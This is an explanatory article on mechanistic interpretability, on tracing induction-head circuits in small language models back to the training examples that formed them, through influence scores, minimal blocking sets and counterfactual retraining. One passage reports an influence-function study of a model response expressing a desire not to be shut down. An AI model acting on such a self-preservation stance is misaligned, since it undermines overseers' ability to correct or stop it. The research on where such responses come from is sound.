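# Tracing a neural network's circuits to the training examples that formed them

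## What is a circuit, and what does it mean to trace one to its training data?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters, which engineers set by training the network on examples. After training, small sets of parts inside the network sometimes work together to carry out one identifiable computation. Such a set is called a circuit. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work internally, have described a number of circuits in detail. Tracing a circuit to its training data means trying to find which training examples caused it to form.

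Most of the direct evidence concerns the induction circuit, which continues a text by copying whatever followed the current word the last time it appeared. This evidence comes from small language models, with 3 million to 160 million parameters, and it is unclear how much of it applies to models thousands of times larger.

### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each sequence of tokens, the model assigns a raw score, or logit, to every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Training needs no human labels because the text already contains the correct next token. The loss on one prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss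 of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 65,536 tokens would have a loss of about 11.1.

In each step of training, the model makes predictions on a batch of sequences. Software then computes the gradient, which measures how the batch's average loss would change if any one weight changed slightly, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The next step uses a new batch. A training example (one sequence shown to the model) therefore affects the network through what its gradient contributes to the shift at the step where it appears, and all later steps build on the shifted weights.

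Researchers can see when a circuit appeared by examining checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained twelve small models for 10,000 steps of roughly a million tokens each and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps.

### What an attention head computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each position in the text. The vector starts as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer in turn adds information to it. The components that add this information each have their own weights. They include neurons, which work on one position at a time, and attention heads, which carry information from one position to another.

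An attention head has four matrices of weights. The query matrix, W_Q, turns the vector at the current position into a query, and the key matrix, W_K, turns the vector at each position up to and including the current one into a key. The head compares the query with each key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products:

score(t, j) = (W_Q x_t) · (W_K x_j) / √d

Here x_t is the vector at the current position t, x_j is the vector at position j, and d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. A high score means a good match. The head raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives attention weights that add up to 1. "The head attends to position 2" means position 2 gets most of the weight.

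The value matrix, W_V, extracts some content from each position, the head averages that content according to the attention weights, and the output matrix, W_O, writes the result into the vector at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, and W_V and W_O determine what it copies from them.

### The induction circuit, worked through

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described the induction circuit, in very small transformers. Later work builds on the account by Olsson and colleagues, who defined the circuit in a way that researchers can measure and traced how it appears over training. The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers.

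Take the five tokens A B C D A, where each letter can stand for any token at all. The pattern suggests that B comes next. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the position just before it and writes down which token it found there. Each vector then holds two pieces of information:

| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
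| 2 | B | preceded by A |
| 3 | C | preceded by B |
| 4 | D | preceded by C |
| 5 | A | preceded by D |

In a later layer, the induction head acts at position 5, where its query carries the identity of the current token, A. Its keys come from the marks in the last column, so the query matches only at position 2. If the match scores 4 and the other four positions score 0, position 2 receives about 93% of the attention. The value and output matrices use the identity of the token there, B, to raise the logit of B as the next token.

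Where the head attends depends on the token before B and hardly at all on B itself, which matters only as the token to copy. This rule works for any A and any B, unlike a memorised table of which words tend to follow which.

The circuit needs two layers because an attention score depends on only two vectors, and in an ordinary one-layer model the vector at position 2 contains B but no trace of A. Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in their ordinary one-layer models. They then altered the architecture so that every head could blend the key at each position with the key at the position before it, which serves the same function as a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models went through the same abrupt transition as deeper models, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

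This simple account of induction heads is incomplete. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, reported a replication in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. His group replaced each head's attention with an idealised rule and measured how much of the damage from removing the head this undid. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, a simple version of the matching rule recovered about 65%, and letting it match on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, which leaves about a quarter of the head's contribution unaccounted for. The mechanism can also vary. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that the earlier head copies the position of the previous A and the induction head attends to the token after it.

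### Scoring a head, and watching it appear

Since the wiring varies and is hard to read off the weights of larger models, researchers detect induction heads by their behaviour. The prefix-matching score measures, on repeated text, how strongly a head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. Olsson and colleagues repeated a string of 25 random tokens four times, recorded the attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies, and averaged over ten such texts. They used random tokens so that only the repetition would make the next token predictable, which keeps knowledge of language from affecting the score.

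A head can pass this test without being an induction head, because an induction head must also copy, meaning that it raises the logit of the token it attends to. In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads matched prefixes well but lowered that logit. Previous-token heads have a simpler score, which is their average attention to the previous position in ordinary text.

Olsson and colleagues computed these scores at successive checkpoints and found that induction heads appeared abruptly. In every model with more than one layer, some heads went from low to high prefix-matching scores between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, or 1 and 3 billion in the small models. This change left a visible bump in the loss curve, and at the same time the models became much better at using earlier context to predict later tokens.

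The opening of the first Harry Potter novel shows how the change affects predictions of particular words. After the transition, a model predicts the end of "Dursleys" much better, because the name has already appeared. It does worse on the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" both times before and the circuit copies that earlier pattern.

A circuit's formation window is the stretch of training steps in which its score rises from noise to a stable level. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) located such windows in Pythia, an openly released family of language models. They used a shorter test, with 8 to 20 random tokens repeated once. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has 24 attention heads, the strongest induction head rose from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5, most steeply between steps 1,200 and 2,000. The starting value of 0.1 is close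 to what a head would score by spreading its attention evenly, which in texts this short gives any one token between 3% and 11%. Chen and colleagues had to retrain the models themselves because the public Pythia checkpoints are too far apart to show the rise.

It is less certain how sudden the rise is in large models, because Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each of their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The gap between checkpoints doubled each time, and in most of these models only one checkpoint falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

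The timing also gives little evidence about which data mattered. Each model was trained once, and all the models trained on a given dataset received the same examples in the same order, so the agreement between their formation windows could be partly due to the data, the architecture or both. In the small models, the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, kept rising until 1.5 billion tokens, partway through the window. However, small models trained only on internet books went through the same change as those trained on a mixture of web pages, books and code. The circuit can therefore form without web pages or code, but this does not identify which passages in the books built it.

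### Which parts, which outputs, which origins

Researchers ask three questions about trained networks that are easy to confuse.

Anyone with the finished weights can study which parts of the network produce an output, without seeing the training data. Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time while running their small models, more than 50,000 removals in total, and recorded how the predictions changed. If "Dursleys" becomes less likely when a head is missing, the head was contributing to that prediction. The result would be the same whatever training had produced those weights.

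Researchers can estimate which training examples affected an output without examining the network's internal parts. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes work of this kind on models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one response, a model expressed a desire not to be shut down. For the smallest model, the training sequences with the most estimated influence on that response shared strings of words with it, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest, they shared themes with the response, such as survival.

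Circuit tracing means finding which training examples caused a part of the network to form. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers had neglected this problem because those in interpretability mostly treated circuits as fixed objects and those in data attribution mostly studied the model's outputs.

The training examples that influenced an output can differ from those that formed the circuit involved, even when the output is a single word. Suppose a model completes "Dursleys" correctly on its second appearance. A copy of the novel in the training data could have taught the model that name directly, which would affect the output without helping to form the induction head. The head could have formed partly from a file of repetitive computer code that never mentions the Dursleys. A search for the examples behind the output would return both kinds without distinguishing them.

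To isolate the head, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly it promotes the correct token on repeated random sequences, and looked only at its own weights. Such a measure is called a probe function, and it has to change smoothly with the weights. They acknowledge that looking only at an induction head's own weights leaves out any help an example gives indirectly, by improving the previous-token head that supplies its marks.

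### Why the text that activates a circuit may not have built it

The text that makes a circuit respond most strongly is not necessarily the text that formed it. For example, researchers detect induction heads with strings of random tokens that they generate for the test. The model never trained on those strings, so they can't be the head's origin.

There are also more general reasons why the text that activates a circuit can differ from the text that formed it. Researchers measure activation on a head that already exists, but the examples that built it acted on weights that did not yet do its job. How much an example changes the weights also depends on the model's errors. Once the induction head works well, another page of repeated text will activate it strongly but change the weights very little, because there is little loss left to correct. A circuit also has several parts, and text that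 helps a previous-token head form could in principle contain no repetition at all, unlike the text that activates the finished circuit.

Chen and colleagues added extra text to the training data and measured the induction head's score. In one condition, they chose the text by its estimated influence on the head. In another, they used control text with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, matched for subject area and predictability. The text chosen by influence strengthened the head more, so repetition does not account for the whole effect, although the experiment does not show what the control text lacked. Resemblance is still some use as a clue, since the examples with the highest estimated influence included plenty of XML, LaTeX and junk strings full of repeats.

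### Influence scores and counterfactual retraining

The straightforward way to find out whether a training example mattered is to retrain the network without it. Doing this for every candidate is impractical. Chen and colleagues examined a part of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model's training that contains 1,024,000 sequences, and testing them one by one would take over a million runs.

An influence score replaces all those runs with an estimate of how much a chosen quantity would change if training gave one example slightly more weight. Anthropic describes this as asking what would happen if someone added another copy of the example to the dataset. The quantity can be the probability of a particular response or, for circuit tracing, the value of a probe function. The calculation roughly compares the direction in which the example pushes the weights with the direction that would increase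 the quantity. More of the example should strengthen the circuit if the score is positive and weaken it if the score is negative.

Influence scores estimate the effect of small changes to single examples. Removing an example entirely is a bigger change, and it may have little effect if a thousand other examples teach the same thing. Chen and colleagues therefore say that influence scores alone do not establish causation, and they check the scores by counterfactual retraining. They retrain the model with the same settings, random seed and data order, but remove or repeat the high-scoring examples. They remove an example by canceling its gradient and leaving the rest of the batch unchanged, so that every other example is still used at its original training step.

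A second run with the same number of examples removed at random serves as the control, because losing up to a tenth of the data might delay a circuit's formation regardless of which examples are removed. If removing the high-scoring examples delays the rise in the head's score but removing random ones does not, then the high-scoring examples contributed to the head's formation. The test applies only to the group as a whole. For the 14-million-parameter model, the group contained 100,000 examples, and a delay would not show how many of them the circuit needed.

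## When is a set of examples minimally responsible for a circuit?

Even when removing a large group of examples delays a circuit's formation, removing a much smaller group, or a completely different one, might have had the same effect. To ask how few examples are responsible, researchers have to define responsibility, which involves several choices with no obviously correct answer.

### Blocking sets and sufficient sets

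Let D be the set of candidate examples, such as all the sequences in the stretch of training under study. For any subset S of D, let q(S, t, s) be the circuit's score at training step t when the model trains on only S and all the data outside D. The random seed s fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. The circuit counts as formed when its score is at least a chosen threshold τ. Suppose it forms in the ordinary run, so q(D, t, s) ≥ τ.

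- A blocking set is a subset B whose removal keeps the score too low: q(D \ B, t, s) < τ, where D \ B means D without B.
- A sufficient set is a subset A that is enough when all the other candidates are gone: q(A, t, s) ≥ τ.
- A blocking or sufficient set is minimal if it loses that property when any one example leaves it. For a blocking set, leaving means going back into the training data.

A blocking set B is necessary in the sense that the circuit can't reach τ by step t without at least one example from B. Chen and colleagues use "necessity" and "sufficiency" more loosely. They call high-scoring examples sufficient because adding extra copies of them to the full training data speeds up a head's formation, which doesn't show that the examples would be enough by themselves.

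The full set D is always sufficient and usually blocking too, so only small sets are informative. A minimal set need not be the smallest, because a circuit could have one minimal blocking set with two examples and another with ten.

If adding examples never lowers the score, every blocking set must share at least one example with every sufficient set. Otherwise, removing the blocking set would leave a sufficient set intact, and the circuit would still form. In real data, adding examples may lower the score, since some have negative influence scores. A blocking set could then pass the one-at-a-time test for minimality even though a much smaller set inside it also blocks the circuit.

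### How the choices change the answer

Suppose a head's score passes 0.3 at step 1,600 in the ordinary run and at step 1,800 in a run without B. With a threshold of 0.3, B is a blocking set at step 1,700 but not at step 1,900. With a threshold of 0.15, B may not be a blocking set even at step 1,700, because the run without B may already have passed 0.15. The result also depends on which score is used. If removing B left a head's attention pattern intact but stopped it from copying, B would block the circuit under a copying score but not under the prefix-matching score.

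A set that delays a circuit blocks it at only some steps, while a set that prevents it blocks it at every step until training ends. Even then, the circuit might have formed in a longer run. This distinction matters for the real experiments because Chen and colleagues report that their models eventually reached similar scores with or without the high-scoring examples.

The seed is harder to deal with. *f-INE* (2025) points out that influence scores can change when the same data arrive in a different order. Researchers can fix the seed and study a single run, an approach that *MAGIC* (2025) introduces as single-model data attribution. Any change in the score then comes from the change in the data, but the set they find may be specific to that run. They can instead average over seeds, but the average can hide differences between runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec,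 Reid and colleagues (2025) identified examples that drastically change the distribution of a measurement across runs without necessarily changing its mean. Suppose ten ordinary runs all score 0.35, while without B five score 0.5 and five score 0.2. The mean is still 0.35, but if the threshold is 0.3, the circuit fails to form in half the runs without B. It therefore seems better to report the share of seeds for which removing a set prevents the circuit from forming.

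### Five equivalent examples

Suppose five training examples have the same effect on a circuit, and the circuit forms if at least three of them are present. It still forms if any two are removed, but not if any three are. There are ten ways to choose three examples from five, so there are ten minimal blocking sets. Any three examples are also enough for the circuit to form, so the same ten sets are the minimal sufficient sets. Each example belongs to six of the ten.

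Minimal blocking and sufficient sets have the same size here only because of the numbers chosen. If there were six examples and the circuit still needed any three of them to form, a minimal sufficient set would still have three members, but blocking the circuit would require removing four.

The simplest measure of how much credit each of the five examples should get is leave-one-out, which *Data Shapley* (2019) describes as the performance lost by removing one item from the training data. If a formed circuit counts as 1 and an unformed one as 0, each example gets 1 − 1 = 0 because the circuit still forms without it. This is correct for single removals, but it doesn't mean the five examples are irrelevant.

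The Shapley value, from game theory, averages an example's contribution over every order in which the examples could join the dataset. These orders are hypothetical and unrelated to the order of training. The circuit forms when the third example joins, and each example is third in a fifth of the orders, so each gets 1/5. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) describes the Shapley value as the only measure that satisfies four standard conditions. Two of them are enough to give 1/5 here, because they require that equivalent examples get equal values and that the values add up to the total effect, which is 1.

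Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* instead defines an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that event. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters would have to switch sides before any one vote was decisive, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In the five-example case, removing two examples leaves three, all of which the circuit needs, so k is 2 and each example has a degree of 1/3. Unlike Shapley values, these degrees need not add up to 1.

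The measures differ more clearly if the number of examples that the circuit needs changes:

| Examples needed, out of five | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility | Size of minimal blocking sets | Size of minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The Shapley value divides the credit fairly, but it is the same in every row, so it doesn't show how many examples the circuit could lose. The degree of responsibility does show this, and if extra examples never hurt the circuit, it equals 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal blocking set that contains the example. Computing it is hard because it requires finding that set.

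It is also debatable whether single examples should get credit at all. Halpern later revised his account of causation in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Under the revised definition, every group of six voters is a cause of the 11–0 win, so each voter is part of 252 causes. *What caused what?* (2017) objects that this needlessly multiplies the voters' causal power, and proposes that only one group of six is the actual cause, although nothing determines which. Either view is a reason not to speak of "the" minimal set for a circuit. In the five-example case, two careful studies could find minimal blocking sets that share only one example.

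### Why the top of a ranking may not be the smallest set

Scoring each example separately and taking the k highest can fail to find a small responsible set when examples are redundant. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that, in a simple model, if every kind of case has at least two training points, every point's leave-one-out score is 0, so the choice of the top k is arbitrary.

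Shapley values avoid the ties but can still lead to the wrong set. If an induction circuit needs at least one of two examples that teach the previous-token head, and at least one of ten that teach the induction head, the Shapley value is 5/12 for each of the two and 1/60 for each of the ten. The top two examples are the smallest blocking set, but they are not sufficient because neither teaches the induction head. The smallest sufficient sets contain one example of each kind, so a single ranking can't be relied on to find both the smallest blocking set and a smallest sufficient set.

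Something similar happens in practice. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes an experiment that used influence scores to select 500 to 5,000 images of handwritten digits and trained a small network on only those images. The network did worse than one trained on a random selection, because the high-scoring images left out some digits entirely.

Examples can also interact, so that the effect of removing a group differs from the sum of its members' separate effects. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested influence scores for groups using logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. For each of five datasets, the researchers constructed 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data, and compared the scores with the results of retraining. The scores ranked the groups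 well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated the size of the effect. A search that adds examples until the predicted effect is large enough will therefore tend to pick more than it needs. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the scores agree poorly with retraining, so the good agreement depends partly on the datasets they used.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, worked out what goes wrong in linear regression, where a formula gives the exact effect of each removal. If the data contain c identical copies of a point, removing all of them has

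c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. Here h is the point's leverage, which measures how strongly it pulls the fitted line towards itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. With two copies and h = 0.4, removing both has six times the effect of removing one. A pair of copies with modest individual scores can therefore outweigh the two points at the top of the ranking. The opposite can happen too: removing the two points with the largest individual effects may change the result less than removing just one of them.

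One remedy is to remove the most influential example, refit the model, score the remaining examples again and repeat. Hu and colleagues found that this worked better than a single ranking for linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network. It can still fail because it never puts back an example it has removed. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives a case with five data points in which the most influential set of three doesn't include the most influential single point.

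Konrad and Kuschnig can find the best set exactly for some targets, such as the slope of a regression line. The effect of removing a set S is W(S)/G(S), where W sums a number w over the removed points and G sums another number, c, over the remaining points. Their algorithm starts with a guess η for the best ratio, scores every point as w + ηc, and takes the k points with the highest scores. It then calculates the ratio for that set, uses it as the next guess, and repeats until the set stops changing. The result is provably the best set of size k for the given inputs. Nobody has a comparable formula for a circuit's score after thousands of training steps.

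Without such a formula, the number of possible sets is a serious obstacle. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that checking every set of 10 points out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set, and that checking every set of 11 would take about four and a half years. The 1,024,000 sequences that Chen and colleagues examined form more than 500 billion pairs, and testing each pair would require a training run.

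Step-by-step selection would still be guaranteed to achieve about 63% of the best possible effect if each removal added no more than the one before. Hu and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold in general. The five-example case violates it, because the first two removals do nothing and the third stops the circuit.

### What researchers have done for predictions

Most tools for finding small sets come from work on predictions. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) defined the data support of an image as the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes newly trained models misclassify it on average. This is a smallest blocking set for a prediction. The score is the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any wrong class, and the threshold is zero.

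They trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10's training set. This was feasible because each network took only 17 seconds to train. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula, or datamodel, which gives every training photograph a weight and predicts the margin by adding up the weights of the photographs used in training. To estimate the data support, they removed the 10 photographs with the highest weights, then 20, then 40 and so on, retraining each time. They then estimated how many removals would bring the margin to zero, and added 20% to be safe.

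About half of the 300 test images studied had an estimated data support of 250 photographs or fewer (the paper's introduction says under 200), and a fifth had one of under 40. For more than 90% of the images, retraining confirmed that removing the estimated set caused a misclassification. Those sets therefore block the prediction, but smaller ones may exist. The estimates also depended heavily on the search method, since the best alternative needed more than 600 removals instead of 40 to reach the same fifth of the images. A large blocking set, such as 100,000 examples removed in a circuit experiment, may therefore only mean that the search was poor.

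Adding up weights worked well even though sums can fail badly, probably in part because training on random halves reduces redundancy among the examples. In the five-example case, a single example never makes a difference when the other four are present. If each of the other four has an even chance of being absent, exactly two of them remain in 3 out of 8 runs, and the fifth example is then decisive. The weights can therefore reflect the influence of examples that leave-one-out misses, but estimating them requires a very large number of training runs.

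In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) looked for a method that needs less computation. They classified short texts with logistic regression and added up the training examples' influence scores, starting from the highest, until the total was enough to change the predicted class. They then recalculated the scores to look for a smaller set within the first. For movie reviews represented by word counts, this reduced the average set from 247 examples to 151, out of 6,920 in training. The method found a set for 78% of the reviews, and retraining without that set almost always changed the prediction. It found a set for only about a tenth of the student essays.

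Smaller sets were sometimes less reliable. For tweets represented by features from a neural network, the extra step reduced the average set from 858 to 569 examples, but the share of predictions that changed after retraining also fell, from 73% to 68%. Yang and colleagues also caution that several different sets may flip the same prediction, and that the set may depend on the random seed when a model's training involves chance.

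The size of the set also depends on what researchers do to the examples. Ilyas and colleagues could flip half of the CIFAR-10 predictions by mislabeling 35 training photographs per image, and *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) builds a search method around relabeling. For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be to edit the text. Researchers can't tell from a blocking set defined by removal how few edits would be enough to block the circuit.

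### From a prediction to a circuit score

These methods need changes before they can be used on circuits. A classifier's prediction changes when the margin crosses zero, but the prefix-matching score has no natural threshold at which a head becomes an induction head. Reporting the size of the blocking set for a range of thresholds and training steps would be more informative than reporting it for one of each. The regression methods also compare models that have finished training, whereas a circuit forms partway through, while the weights are still changing quickly.

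A circuit, unlike a test image, may not stay in the same place from run to run. Removing examples could cause a different head to become the induction head, and the original head's score would then collapse even though the model still had an induction circuit. Changing the seed might have the same effect. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of attention heads that help models interpret ambiguous words, leaves open whether such heads appear at similar times and places in nine versions of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model with different seeds. To test whether a set blocks the circuit and not just one head, researchers should use the highest score among all the heads in the model. They can still use a probe function for one head to decide which examples to try removing.

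Showing that a set of examples blocks a circuit takes one training run per seed, but showing that the set is minimal takes another run for each example in it. A set of 100,000 examples would need 100,000 more runs. Without them, the experiment gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest blocking set.

A lower limit on the size of a blocking set sometimes takes less computation to find. If researchers divide the candidates into 20 separate parts and the circuit forms from any one part alone, a blocking set must include at least one example from each part, so it has at least 20 members. This assumes that adding examples never prevents the circuit from forming. Chen and colleagues found that an induction head's score still rose noticeably when they randomly masked 95% of the examples in the window, which suggests that such a division may be possible, although a noticeable rise may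 not reach the chosen threshold. The limit can also be far too low. In the five-example case, any two sufficient sets overlap, so this method shows only that a blocking set needs at least one member, when it actually needs three.

The problem is much easier with designed data, where the experimenter knows which examples are equivalent. If five examples are interchangeable, only the number present matters, so six runs per seed can replace the 32 needed to test every subset.

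## How is a training example scored by its effect on one component?

Chen and colleagues rank training examples by influence score to choose which ones to try removing. They calculate the score by adapting a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s for much simpler models.

### From one extra copy to a score

Let θ stand for all the weights of a model, L(z, θ) for its loss on a training example z, and R(θ) for its average loss over all N training examples. Suppose training has reached the weights θ̂ that make R as small as possible. Now give z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

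R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of z to the data, and setting it to −1/N amounts to removing z.

The extra weight moves the minimum to a new point, θ̂_ε. The gradient is zero at any minimum, so

∇R(θ̂_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂_ε) = 0

If ε is small, the new minimum is close to the old one, and ∇R at the new point is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + H(θ̂_ε − θ̂). Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that gives the curvature of R, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as each weight changes. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ was a minimum. This leaves

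θ̂_ε − θ̂ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The last step brings in the quantity of interest, f, which can be anything that changes smoothly with the weights. By the chain rule, a small move in the weights changes f by the dot product of that move with ∇f. Dividing by ε gives the influence score:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Usually, f is the loss on a test example, so a negative score means that more weight on z in training would lower that loss. When f instead measures how well an attention head performs its function, a positive score means that more weight on z would strengthen the head.

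### How curvature changes the ranking

Suppose a component has only two weights. The curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them. The gradient of f is (2, 1), so raising either weight increases f. One training example has the loss gradient (−4, 0) and another has (0, −3).

If we ignore the curvature and score each example by the negative dot product of the gradients, the first example scores 8 and the second scores 3. Including the curvature reverses the order. Extra weight ε on the first example moves the model's weights by ε(1, 0), which raises f by 2ε. The same extra weight on the second example moves them by ε(0, 3), which raises f by 3ε.

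The first example pushes harder on its weight, but moving that weight by a given amount raises the average training loss four times as much as moving the other. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a study of how to choose data for controlling a model's activations, describes how the correction for curvature generally favours influence that is specific to a concept over changes that would disturb the model broadly.

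### Scoring a head by how well it does its job

Mechanistic Data Attribution, the method of Chen and colleagues, changes the formula in two ways. It replaces the test loss with a probe function, and it computes the gradients and the curvature only for the component's own weights, θ_sub:

score(z) = −∇_sub L(z)ᵀ H_sub⁻¹ ∇_sub f_probe

For a previous-token head, the probe is the average attention the head pays to the preceding token. With M random sequences of T tokens each, it is

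f_prev = (1/M) Σ_m [ 1/(T − 1) · Σ_{t=2…T} A_m(t, t − 1) ]

where A_m(t, t − 1) is the attention weight from position t to position t − 1 in sequence m. The probe equals 1 if the head always attends entirely to the preceding token. Only the query and key matrices determine where a head attends, so these two matrices make up θ_sub.

The probe for an induction head also has to measure copying. Chen and colleagues build sequences by repeating a block of random tokens. At each position t, they find the most recent earlier position ρ(t) with the same token, and take the token after it, y_t, as the one to copy. In A B C D A, the final A matches position 1, so the token to copy is B. The probe is

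f_ind = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_t r_t · u(y_t)

where the inner sum covers every position that has a token to copy. The vector r_t is what the head writes at position t, and u(y_t) is the column for token y_t in the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final vectors into logits. Their dot product is the head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct token. Copying requires the head both to attend to the right place and to write the right content, so θ_sub contains all four of its matrices.

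This probe doesn't subtract the head's contribution to the logits of other tokens, so a head that raised every logit equally would improve its probe value without changing any probabilities. The retraining experiments use the prefix-matching score to evaluate the head, which gives some protection against this problem because that score depends only on attention. Chen and colleagues also tried selecting text with a probe that measured only prefix matching, but that text strengthened the head less than text selected with the copying probe.

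The gradient of a simplified probe suggests why repetitive text tends to score highly. Suppose a head should attend from position t to position j*, and the probe is the logarithm of the attention it pays there. Chen and colleagues show that the gradient for the query matrix is

(1/√d) W_K (x_{j*} − x̄) x_tᵀ

where x̄ is the average of the vectors the head currently reads, weighted by attention. Following this gradient makes the query from x_t a better match for whatever distinguishes the target from the other positions. A training example scores well on this part of the calculation if reducing its own loss calls for a similar change, which is often the case when a text repeats itself. The gradient also disappears when the head already attends entirely to j*, because x̄ then equals x_{j*}. The scores therefore depend on how far the head has developed when researchers compute them.

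### Approximating the curvature

Even for one head, the Hessian can be very large. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, a head's query and key matrices each have 32 rows and 128 columns. Together they have 8,192 weights, so their Hessian has 67 million entries. In OLMo-2-7B, an openly released model with 7 billion parameters, the same two matrices have about a million weights, and their Hessian has more than a trillion entries.

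Chen and colleagues approximate the curvature with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It relies on the structure of a linear layer, which multiplies an input vector x by a matrix W. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for the weight W_ij is g_i x_j. The curvature linking W_ij to another weight W_kl is roughly the average of g_i x_j g_k x_l over many tokens.

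The simpler method, K-FAC, assumes that the inputs and the output gradients are statistically independent. The average then splits into two factors:

average(g_i g_k) × average(x_j x_l)

The first factors form a table S, and the second form a table A. For the query and key matrices of one OLMo-2-7B head, S has 256 rows and columns and A has 4,096. Software can invert each table separately, which is far easier than inverting a table with a million rows.

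The independence assumption can give the wrong size for the curvature. Suppose a layer has one weight, and half the tokens have x = 2 and g = 2 while the other half have x = 0 and g = 0. The averages of x² and g² are both 2, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as their product, 4, but the average of (gx)² is 8. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds in weight space but remeasures the curvature along each one using the gradients of individual examples, which would give 8 in this case.

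An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so the effect of changing the query matrix depends on the key matrix, and vice versa. Treating the two matrices as separate blocks would set this interaction to zero, so Chen and colleagues stack them into one taller matrix. Both matrices are applied to the same input vectors, so they share the table A. With the matrices stacked, S includes the products of query gradients with key gradients.

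The method divides an induction head's weights into three blocks: the query and key matrices together, the value matrix, and the output matrix. The attention score depends only on the product of the query and key matrices, but the method keeps them as two matrices because K-FAC applies to layers of the form Wx and training adjusts each matrix, not the product. The value and output matrices are in separate blocks partly because the value matrix reads the vector at a single position, while the output matrix receives a mixture from many positions. The head's total score is the sum of the three block scores, which assumes that any remaining interaction between the blocks is negligible.

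### The three phases and their cost

The algorithm first estimates the curvature of the head's weights from a subset of the training data. It then computes the gradient of the probe and multiplies it by the inverse curvature to get a single vector v. In the two-weight example, v is (0.5, 1). Finally, for each training example, it computes the loss gradient for the head's weights and takes the negative of its dot product with v. Sorting the examples by these values gives the ranking.

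This order saves a lot of work because the computationally intensive inverse is applied once rather than once per example. For the induction head in the 14-million-parameter model, the third phase covers every sequence from training steps 1,000 to 1,999, with 1,024 sequences in each step. Chen and colleagues considered it infeasible to score the entire training set, so the ranking excludes examples from outside the chosen steps, however much they helped.

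Their timings, in hours on an A100 graphics processor, are as follows:

| Model | A100 hours |
|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 11.6 |
| Pythia-31M | 14 |
| Pythia-70M | 16.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 47.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 80 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 384 |

The paper's main text calls this growth in compute sub-linear, while the appendix calls it approximately linear. "Sub-linear" seems the better description, since the largest model has about 500 times as many parameters as the smallest but needs only 33 times the compute. Restricting the calculation to one head reduces the compute, but the amount still depends on model size, because getting the gradient for a head's weights requires running the whole model on each example and working backwards from the loss through all the later layers.

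Much of the third phase repeats work done in training, which computes gradients for the same examples and then discards them. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) describes a tool that saves a compressed version of each example's gradient during training, along with the statistics needed for a K-FAC correction. This avoids one or two later passes through the data. Recording added 2.6% to the time taken to fine-tune the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, compared with 10.7% for the best configuration of LogIX, an existing tool that can also record during training. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%.

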